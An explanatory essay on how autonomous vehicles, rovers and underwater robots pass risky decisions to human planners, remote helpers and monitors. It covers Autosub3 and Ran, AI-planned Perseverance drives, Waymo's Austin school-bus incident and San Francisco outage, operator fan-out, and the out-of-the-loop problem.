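Three in-house experts judged that a collision like this one had a 58 percent chance of causing a loss. After adding the collision to the model, the team estimated a risk of about 5 percent for each extra mission and 9 percent for the two together. The Director approved both missions, and both succeeded. But the published curve gives those figures only if the 48 kilometres of monitoring count towards the 100 kilometres that each mission would travel under ice. If the vehicle first travels 48 kilometres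 in open water and then 100 under the ice, the same curve gives about 8 percent for each mission and 15 percent for the pair. The Director might well have approved the missions at this higher risk too, but he made his decision using the lower estimates.

Brito and Griffiths call the procedure a success, and it clearly succeeded in separating how likely a loss was from how much risk the science justified, with a different person responsible for each question. The team also learned from it where the risk was concentrated, early enough to act. It is much harder to tell whether the probabilities were right, because even a vehicle with a 40 percent chance of being lost would probably return, as Autosub3 did.

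The University of Gothenburg's more recent loss of its vehicle Ran shows why institutions keep taking this risk. Ran once spent 27 days travelling back and forth under an Antarctic ice shelf. The university reports that it covered more than 1,000 kilometres, reached 17 kilometres into the cavity and produced high-resolution maps of the underside of the ice. In January 2024, Ran completed several dives under Thwaites Glacier but failed to appear at its programmed meeting point after the last dive planned for the expedition. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones did not find it, according to *Underwater droid AUV Ran has gone missing under an Antarctic glacier* (2024). The university later wrote, in *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, that its most groundbreaking results had come from risky missions under floating glaciers, and that it lost Ran on one of them. It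 has ordered a new vehicle and expects delivery in winter 2026/27.

Autonomy created the high-risk decision to send an AUV under the ice by making such missions possible. Planners did not take this decision over from a pilot, because no pilot could have gone there. They have time to decide that a pilot would lack, although much less of it once the ship is on site and the vehicle has just hit something.

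### Driving on Mars

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so no one on Earth can steer a rover around rocks in real time. Smith, Mott and Williams note in *Robot, Take the Joystick* that rovers and other current space systems still rely on people for some functions, often to judge the situation and decide what to do next. For NASA's Perseverance rover, human rover planners usually choose a series of waypoints and mark areas the rover must avoid. They also set limits, such as how far it may tilt. When driving autonomously, the rover photographs the ground ahead, maps it and picks its own way around obstacles to the next waypoint. If it exceeds a limit, it stops and waits for instructions.

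Under the threshold rule, a rover is much better placed than a vehicle under the ice. A needless stop loses the rest of the day's drive, a missed hazard could end the mission, and a parked rover is usually safe. The planners can therefore choose very cautious limits, and if the rover reaches one and stops, they have hours to study the pictures. But the limits cover only what someone thought to measure. In 2005 another NASA rover, Opportunity, kept turning its wheels in a soft ripple of sand until it had dug itself in, and engineers needed about five weeks to get it out. They later had it check during drives for wheels that turned without moving it forward. This check takes little effort, but nobody had made it routine on those drives before the rover got stuck.

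Planners have recently begun to pass some of their own work to software. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced in January 2026 that its Perseverance rover had completed two drives on routes planned by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. The model analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced the waypoints. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them. The rover then drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later.

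A simulation of this kind can catch commands that the rover's software would reject or that would take the rover past a limit. It is less useful against a hazard missing from the data. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reported that JPL's engineers needed to make only minor changes to the model's plans. In one place, the engineers divided the route more finely because ground-level images that the model had not seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. The model drafted the routes, and people still decided whether to drive them. Two short drives are too few to show how often such a plan would be dangerous without review, or whether reviewers would stay as careful after approving hundreds of good plans.

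### How space companies choose a level of autonomy

The team wrote down a probability and a limit for the work under the ice. Interviews that Smith and colleagues held in November 2023 suggest that decisions about how much a robot should do by itself are usually less tidy. They asked five people from five space companies, most of them engineers who had become managers or executives, how they choose a level of autonomy.

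Some of the reasons for autonomy were physical. One interviewee described a mission with a signal delay of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes, so a person on Earth could not take part in them. Without autonomy, large fleets would need thousands of coordinated operators. But computers that can survive in space are often too weak for the most demanding software, and some companies wanted people to control a new robot until they had seen how it behaved.

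Cost mattered at least as much, and the interviewees disagreed about whether autonomy was worth the money. One said that with autonomy "you're spending $100 to save a nickel" and called humans "the cheapest computers that we have". Another thought that building autonomy in now would pay off heavily later, because without it a company has to train staff for interventions that it rarely needs.

Several interviewees also feared what people would do with the controls. One did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". One company nevertheless let people abort its robot's operations to increase trust in the system, although its representative said that an abort at the wrong time could "put the whole scenario at higher risk". The representative also said that people want to feel able to take back control even when doing so does not improve safety.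 Another company gave astronauts an unnecessary role in a robot's work so that they would feel involved during a long mission.

The abort option is the clearest case of a decision that designers create for an operator. A person who could otherwise only watch must judge within moments whether the robot is failing, whether stopping is more dangerous than carrying on, and whether people will later blame them for doing nothing. Autosub2 may have shown that an ill-timed abort can cause harm even without a person involved. In *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024), a shorter report on the same interviews, Smith and colleagues nonetheless suggest that it can be important for people to keep control "even if this increases the risk of human error". This is defensible if people would otherwise distrust a safer robot too much to use it, but it is harder to defend to the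 operator who has to decide whether to abort.

Five interviews can show that such reasons exist, but not how common they are. Only one interviewee had worked as a spacecraft operator, and Smith and colleagues say that future studies should include more operators' views. The interviewees also worked for companies that build these systems, so they may see operators as more of a liability than operators see themselves. Still, a manager has little reason to falsely admit that the company added a control that could make things worse.

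### When other people bear the cost

Threshold rules assume that the person who sets the ratio counts all the costs. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, question this. Writing from NASA's Langley Research Center in 2020, they borrow the idea of moral hazard from insurance, where people take more risk because someone else will pay if things go badly. They describe two forms of it:

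- The owner of an autonomous system puts it into use without accepting full responsibility for its failures. Their invented example is a seller who praises a drone's safety and conceals that it often loses its navigation signal. The drone comes down on a flute player in a parade.
- People around the system take more risks because they trust it to keep them safe. A pedestrian who knows that driverless cars always stop might walk out in front of one.

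The first form fits the threshold rule closely. If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, but the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm while strangers bear the rest, the ratio for the company is 9.9. The probability of a real hazard at which the car stops then rises from 1 percent to 9.2 percent, even though everyone has done the arithmetic correctly.

The paper reports no data on whether companies behave like this, and Morris and colleagues call it speculative. Their example of Waymo's early cars in Arizona suggests the opposite, since those cars stopped abruptly and waited so long at junctions that other drivers complained. Liability, regulators and bad publicity can make a company take injuries to strangers into account, and perhaps even give them too much weight. But needless stops can also hurt people outside the company, such as a driver who runs into the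 back of a car that has braked for nothing. A company could give too little weight to both kinds of harm, and it is hard to say in advance which way that would push its threshold.

Under the ice, moral hazard should be weaker, because the institution that accepts the risk also owns the vehicle. Insurance complicates this a little, but *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) reports that the university, which had insured Ran, still had to find someone to cover the deductible and the increase in price since it bought the vehicle. Insurers usually limit moral hazard with a deductible, which leaves part of the loss with whoever takes the risk. Nothing in the university's accounts suggests that insurance made its scientists careless, and the value of the data is reason enough for the dives.

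The second form is less convincing as moral hazard. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car and gets hit bears most of the harm, which doesn't fit the paper's definition. Misplaced trust seems a better description. The same goes for the safety driver who was watching a television show before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Morris and colleagues think she had shifted the risk to the machine, but complacency predicts the same behaviour. Raising the penalty for inattention could distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't test this. Moral hazard implies that people would then watch more carefully, while complacency implies that many would still stop paying attention.

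The behaviour matters to designers whatever its cause. Morris and colleagues cite a driver who admitted to driving illegally around a Waymo car that waited too long at an intersection. This is one anecdote, but if many drivers did the same, each needless stop would be more dangerous than the designers had assumed, so C_F and the best threshold would both be higher. One remedy the paper lists is to make the car less cautious. Designers would then be accepting more missed hazards in return for better behaviour from other drivers, and they could only guess how much improvement they would get for each extra hazard missed. A ratio that was right in testing can also become wrong once the public has learned how the cars behave.

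### One rule, many cases

Designers and planners can use their extra time to test a setting against thousands of recorded cases. The Autosub3 team still had time to change the vehicle when it found that its first plan was far too risky.

The drawback is that identical machines make the same mistakes. If 1,000 drivers each meet the same odd situation once, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of misjudging it, about ten will get it wrong, and very rarely more than 20. If 1,000 identical cars instead follow a single rule that has a 1 percent chance of being wrong for that situation, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that no car makes the mistake and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

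This hardly matters for a single rover or AUV, because there is no fleet to repeat the error. For a taxi company, it makes rare situations that nobody foresaw much more important, and review before release is least likely to catch those. A shared rule is also easier to fix, since engineers can correct it in every car at once, while 1,000 drivers would each have to learn the lesson. But engineers can do this after the first mistake instead of the thousandth only if someone notices the first one, which is likely if it causes a crash but much less likely if it does no harm.

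## Decisions that an unsure robot hands back to a person

Designers know their rules will not fit every situation, so they usually let the robot pass awkward cases to a person. Robotaxis are the best-documented example because of two failures within a month. San Francisco lost much of its power in December 2025, and in January 2026 a remote helper in Michigan gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Texas.

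### From doubt to answer

Waymo's remote helpers do not watch the cars and wait for trouble. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told Congress that the car contacts them when it meets an ambiguous situation. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The software cannot continue, or is not sure enough how to. The car slows or stops if it needs an answer before it can go on.
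2. The car sends a question, and an agent looks at the scene through its cameras.
3. The agent answers, or suggests a lane or a path. Waymo says that advice arrives within seconds on average, and that most of the time the car resolves its question by itself.
4. The software compares the answer with its own picture of the scene. If they conflict, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the car can ask again, or refuse the advice and stay in a safe state.
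5. The car drives on or keeps waiting. If it can't reach an agent in time, it is supposed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road.

The agent never steers, but an answer about whether a bus's red lights are flashing largely settles whether the car waits or goes.

Under the threshold rule for braking, a car could either stop or drive on. Asking is a third option with its own expected cost:

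expected cost of asking = C_A + p × m × C_M + (1 − p) × f × C_F

As before, p is the probability of a real hazard, C_M is the cost of missing one, and C_F is the cost of a needless stop. C_A is the cost of waiting for the helper's answer, m is the chance that the helper overlooks a real hazard, and f is the chance that the helper reports one that isn't there.

Suppose a missed hazard does 99 units of harm, a needless stop does 1 and the delay from asking does 0.1, and the helper makes each kind of mistake 5 percent of the time. Asking then does the least expected harm when the probability of a hazard is between 0.16 and 14 percent. The car should drive on if the probability is below that range and stop without asking if it is above, where the risk of a wrong answer outweighs the harm of a needless stop. If the helper overlooks one hazard in five, the top of the range falls from 14 percent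 to 4 percent. The range also shrinks as answers take longer.

This is only a sketch, and a company may program its cars differently. But it suggests that a car with good evidence that a school bus is loading children shouldn't ask anyone whether it may pass.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms (folding signs on the driver's side) were out. A Waymo car with nobody in it was coming the other way on the same undivided road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes what followed in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

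- The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
- Three cars going the same way as the bus passed it in the next lane.
- The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- A fourth car passed the bus, this one in the lane beside the Waymo car.
- An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
- The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

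The car did well compared with the drivers around it until it requested help. It had correctly stopped, but a person gave it the wrong answer, which led it to commit a violation. Nobody was hurt.

The board has not explained why the agent answered "No". The weather was clear and it was daylight, so poor visibility is an unlikely reason. The agent may have had a bad picture or looked too quickly at a good one, and these faults would need different remedies. In September 2026 the account was still preliminary and the board had not determined a probable cause.

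Waymo's standard reply to worries about bad advice is that the car can reject it. The company told Congress that the onboard system remains "the primary, real-time authority for safe operation". This protects against some mistakes, because if an agent suggests a path with a pedestrian standing in it, the car can detect the pedestrian and refuse. The protection is much weaker when the agent answers a question the car could not settle. A car that is unsure whether the lights are active has little basis for overruling a person who tells it they are not. A more cautious design could keep the car stopped while it is unsure, whatever the agent says, but then there would be little point in asking the agent.

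Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses because of an error in their own software. Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses. After the change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

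Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after the update. In a letter, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a twentieth citation by 1 December. The district said it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses, and that Waymo refused.

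In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true, because most of the incidents could have happened between the update and March. The lack of citations also doesn't prove that there were no violations, since someone has to notice a violation and issue the citation.

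The agency wants to identify what caused the later incidents. If helpers' wrong answers caused some of them, no correction to how a car predicts traffic would have prevented those. Neither the agency's published reason nor Waymo's reply gives a number for such cases.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations that school year and that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing their performance would require a rate per mile or per bus encountered, not just totals. Still, the totals make it harder to argue that handing such decisions to a person is safe in itself.

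### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report's tone reflects that Markey was preparing legislation on the subject, but the report is the first detailed account of practices that companies had mostly kept private.

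All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* reports that Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and that Tesla left the question out of its response letter. Waymo claimed that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile.

The staffing figures put a loose upper limit on that number. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. If every agent worked without a break and each answer took 30 seconds, they could give 8,400 answers an hour, or 2.8 per car. The limit would be higher for each car in use if many were parked. The true rate could be a hundred times lower. HumanProgress argues that such a ratio shows the system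 handles the vast majority of situations without human input, which seems right. The ratio doesn't show how dangerous the remaining situations are, or how often the agents' answers are wrong.

Regulators may know more than the public. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, NHTSA asked for the time and location of any remote assistance and the delay on the connection, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, had evaluated its remote assistance programme against industry best practices. The announcement came a month before the San Francisco power cut and two months before the wrong answer in Austin. Auditors can find a programme sound by the standards of a young industry and still miss how it behaves under a load it has never had.

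The companies were more forthcoming about network delay, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures:

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | – |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

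Markey's office argues that every millisecond can count when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also concedes that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. When a car has stopped to wait for advice, a quarter-second network delay matters much less than the seconds a person needs to understand the scene. Even with a fast connection, the advice can be out of date if, for example, the lights on a bus start flashing just after the agent has looked.

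Delay is more serious when someone drives the car from a distance. Tesla told the senator that its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, it covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. TechYes (2026) quotes Tesla as calling remote driving "the last resort" and "always limited in scope and duration", and notes that most of its robotaxis still carried a safety driver. Waymo says that its agents never drive. A US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo says the team has never done this outside training.

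Waymo was also the only company with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a serious risk because road rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable, particularly for school buses, whose signals an agent may never have encountered while driving. But the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so neither the distance to the Philippines nor the licensing rules there can explain that mistake. A licence also shows that someone can drive, which is a slightly different skill from interpreting an unfamiliar scene from a few camera views within seconds.

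All seven companies promised that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". That promise covers only the risks the vehicle can detect by itself. Several companies also said a car often enters a minimal risk condition if it can't reach an agent in time. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

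### One operator, many robots

A helper who spends a few seconds on each question can serve many cars, and a company saves little on drivers unless its helpers do. Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate the largest number one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a robot works alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out, the number of such robots one operator can handle, is 4 / 1 + 1 = 5. The operator helps each robot in turn while the other four work.

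Fan-out measures how busy the operator is, not what the requests are about. Suppose an early robot makes 12 requests an hour, 1 percent of which involve a dangerous decision, and the company assigns one operator to each robot. Engineers then improve the robot until it makes only 0.6 requests an hour. Because it now handles the easy cases itself, 10 percent of the remaining requests involve a dangerous decision. The company now gives each operator 20 robots.

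| | Early robot | Improved robot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per robot-hour | 12 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous share of requests | 1% | 10% |
| Dangerous decisions per robot-hour | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Robots per operator | 1 | 20 |
| Requests per operator-hour | 12 | 12 |
| Dangerous decisions per operator-hour | 0.12 | 1.2 |

For the same amount of robot work, people now make half as many dangerous decisions, which is good for everyone near the robots. Most of the operators' jobs have gone, and the people who held them no longer face such decisions. Each remaining operator answers as many questions as before, but gets a dangerous one about every 50 minutes instead of about once in eight hours.

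These numbers are invented, and the companies would not give Markey the real ones. The share of handed-back decisions that are dangerous seems likely to rise somewhat as robots improve, because easy, frequent cases supply the most data and are usually simpler to automate. It could fall if engineers deal with the dangerous cases first.

The formula would allow far more than 20 of the improved robots. If an answer takes one minute, each robot works alone for about 99 minutes between requests, and the fan-out is 99 / 1 + 1 = 100. This assumes that the robots politely take turns. In practice their requests arrive at random, so some arrive while the operator is busy with another. A standard queueing model, in which the times between requests and the lengths of the answers both vary at random around their averages, gives these results for a single operator:

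| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before an answer begins | Dangerous decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 14 seconds | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50% | 55 seconds | 3.0 |
| 80 | 78% | 2.9 minutes | 4.7 |
| 100 | 93% | 7.5 minutes | 5.6 |

With 50 robots, the operator is idle half the time, but a robot still waits nearly a minute on average for help to begin. With 100, the average wait is seven and a half minutes. Such waits might be fine for a robot mowing a lawn, but not for one standing in an intersection. The operator also needs time to understand each robot's situation. If that adds a minute to every request, the fan-out falls from 100 to about 50.

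Experiments with drones suggest much lower limits for work that needs more continuous attention. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reviews earlier studies in which a second vehicle improved performance in a target-tracking task, but operators had trouble managing three or more. In simulated surveillance missions with four vehicles, operators' workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered most when they had to communicate. Another study found that operators could neglect their vehicles when unrelated work peaked.

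Those studies show that operators can have trouble well before their average workload looks impossible, but they can't be used to set a limit for robotaxis, which drive themselves between questions. Rebensky and colleagues also cite evidence that people and drones performed best together at a middle level of autonomy, where the machine proposes an action and waits for consent. A good hand-back is similar, but it works only if the person has time to consider each proposal.

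### When every car asks at once

A large company can shorten the queue by letting any agent answer any car. If 70 agents share the requests, each is busy 80 percent of the time, and each answer takes a minute, the same kind of model gives an average wait of less than a second, because at least one agent is almost always free. This holds only if the cars run into trouble independently, which they don't during a power cut.

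Suppose 400 cars each have one question, 40 agents are available, and an answer takes a minute. If the questions are spread over an hour, fewer than seven arrive each minute, and hardly any car has to wait for an agent. If all 400 arrive within the same minute, the last car gets its answer after about ten minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can usually do this without help, but Waymo had programmed them to ask a human agent for confirmation in some cases. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". The checks had worked during smaller outages.

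Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM (around sunset, although Waymo doesn't connect the two), requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended its taxi service and began parking cars or calling them back in larger numbers.

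Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, that ordinary traffic caused some, and that it can't be certain every car needed the help it received. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could handle most of them.

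Waymo also reports that over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car continuing on its way, "driving fully autonomously". That figure would include a car that waited ten minutes for a person to confirm that it may cross and then crossed by itself, so it doesn't show how often a person made the decision.

In the remaining cases, someone had to fetch the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 of these retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this probably confuses the number of stops with the number of cars. At least three Waymo cars between them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

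Cars waiting at intersections also added to the congestion, which may have left more cars needing help and made the queue worse. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, describes images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Someone has to move the cars in the right order to clear such a jam, and that order is hard to work out for an agent who sees one car's question at a time.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, though the software contributed to the surge by requesting mostly unnecessary confirmations. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need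 to regulate how companies use remote operation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars.

It is prudent for a single car to ask a person before it crosses a dark intersection. The designers made this a rule when the fleet was small and only a few cars might ask at the same time. The same rule became dangerous as the fleet grew, because many cars could then ask at once.

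### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to employ enough agents for the busiest day. If demand on that day is ten times the usual level, a company that normally needs 70 agents would need about 700, most of them idle the rest of the year. HumanProgress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, 3,000 cars would need 1,000 operators on duty, which would still be cheaper than employing drivers but would remove much of the saving from autonomy. Companies could instead train other employees as a reserve, but those employees would face dangerous questions with very little practice.

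It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests the cars send. Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and that staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars in it more context and reduces their need for help. One person can then answer a question that hundreds of cars would otherwise have sent separately. But if the marked region includes streets where some signals still work, or misses streets where they don't, every car there gets the same wrong information. The cars would also cross dark intersections with fewer human checks, so the remedy depends on their own judgement. Their 7,000 crossings suggest that this judgement is fairly good, but a person confirmed an unknown number of them.

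Waymo has also introduced a triage system that puts more urgent problems first in the queue. This helps when someone can tell early which problems are urgent, but a car blocking an ambulance may send the same question as a car on an empty street.

To catch wrong answers like the one in Austin, a company could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent misses 5 percent of active school buses and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25 percent. But they would probably see the same pictures. If the pictures in 3 percent of cases are so poor that anyone would miss the signals, the pair still gets about 3 percent wrong. A view from another camera, or a few more seconds of video, might then help more than a second person.

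Second answers also lengthen the queue, because staff have twice as much work if every question needs two. A company can limit the extra work by checking only the answers that would let a car proceed, since a wrong "Yes, it is a school bus" does little more than hold up traffic. The check would have applied in Austin, where the agent's "No" let the car proceed.

The easiest protection against a bad answer is often to stay put, as a car can at a school bus. During the power cut, however, cars that stayed put blocked the streets. A minimal risk condition that is safe for one car may not be safe for dozens of cars in the same neighbourhood, and an engineer who tests one car at a time could easily miss this.

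Pulling over before a stop becomes necessary is better than stopping in the lane, but the car needs free space at the kerb and enough warning to reach it. Once a car is stuck in the lane, someone has to move it, either in person or by remote control, which brings the dangers of delay. In San Francisco, police officers or firefighters moved at least two of the cars. City officials told the hearing that this was not first responders' job and that they should stay focused on emergencies. Waymo's representatives acknowledged the point.

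## What happens to people who only monitor

Waymo's remote helpers wait until a car sends them a question, but safety drivers, airline pilots and the operators of automated plants often get no such prompt. They watch a machine that nearly always works, and when it fails they have to notice, work out what is wrong and take over. People who monitor automation instead of doing the task lose track of the situation and, over time, some of their skill. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

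### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

Suppose a delivery robot makes one dangerous mistake every 100 hours, and the person watching it catches 95 percent of them. In 10,000 hours the robot makes 100 mistakes, and five get past the monitor. Engineers then make the robot ten times more reliable, so it makes ten mistakes instead of 100. If the monitor stayed as alert as before, one mistake would get through every 20,000 hours. But the monitor now sees a mistake only once or twice in a working year. If the monitor catches 80 percent of them, two get through in 10,000 hours, which is better than before but four times as many as the engineers expected. At 50 percent, five get through, and the monitored robot is no safer than the old one.

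These numbers are invented, but they show that a more reliable machine makes the whole arrangement more dangerous only if the share of failures the monitor misses grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. Inattention alone is unlikely to raise that share so much. The more common mistake, though, is probably to assume that the monitor will stay as vigilant as before.

Even someone who monitors attentively may have an outdated picture of the situation. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of a parked car whose front wheel is turned. A driver with good situation awareness sees the wheel, realises that the car might pull out and gets ready to brake. Researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing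 a simulator and asking people about the scene.

People also lose track of what the automation is doing. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes a fatal Turkish Airlines accident in which the automatic throttle reduced power because it had wrongly switched to the mode for the last moments before touchdown. The more modes a system has, and the more often it switches between them by itself, the more easily a person can take an action that would be right in a different mode.

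The argument gives fading skills more weight than the evidence supports. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment from 1958 in which people practised keeping a model plane level and on target while disturbances pushed it around. After a break of one to two years, they did worse in the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of their practice. Other research suggests that people retain this kind of continuous control fairly well and forget the steps of a procedure more easily. A supervisor who has watched a robot for years might therefore still steer it adequately but forget steps in the emergency checklist.

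That is an extrapolation, because those experiments stopped practice entirely and did not study people who supervise automation. A direct test would need one group to give up the automation for a long time while another kept using it, which is hard to arrange. De Winter and colleagues describe the existing evidence as correlational.

The same paper also cites studies in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness, probably because those who had a reason to stay attentive could use the effort they saved on steering to look around.

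Taking over from an automated system is also difficult. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Its designers expected pilots to handle a failure with an existing checklist. But the faulty sensor readings also set off many other alarms, and the pilots were still diagnosing those when MCAS began to act. Van Paassen and colleagues note that the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally at the time, so a person who had been following the sensor's signal could have concluded that the sensor was wrong. However, the pilots' instruments did not show that signal.

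### Air France 447

The best-known accident of this kind happened on 1 June 2009 to an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the captain had left the cockpit to rest when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet.

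The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Holding roughly the same pitch and engine power would have been enough, since the speed readings recovered in about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, and less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

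According to the BEA, the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. This fits the argument about unpractised skills well. They had more than a few seconds to respond, but could not use the time because they did not understand what was happening.

The aircraft's design also contributed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar circumstances and kept control. A sudden takeover can end in a crash, as this one did, but investigating a single accident can't establish how often takeovers go badly or how much years of relying on an autopilot were to blame.

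### The trade-off in the laboratory

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, software that recommends or makes a choice. They varied how much control the participants kept, and then the system failed. Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

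In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, including this one, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to test whether more automation makes results better while it works and worse when it breaks down. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that higher trees fall harder.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. They ranked the conditions of each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and counted two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, with a measure called Kendall's tau:

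tau = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

N is the number of pairs of conditions. C counts the pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher result, D counts those in which it had the lower one, and T counts the ties. Endsley and Kiris's tau for performance after the failure was −0.84. Their five levels of automation give ten pairs, and the more automated condition did worse in seven and tied in three, so tau is −7 / √(10 × 7). A tau of −1 would mean that more automation was worse in every pair. Tau doesn't measure how much worse, since a small but significant difference counts the same as a huge one.

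| As automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
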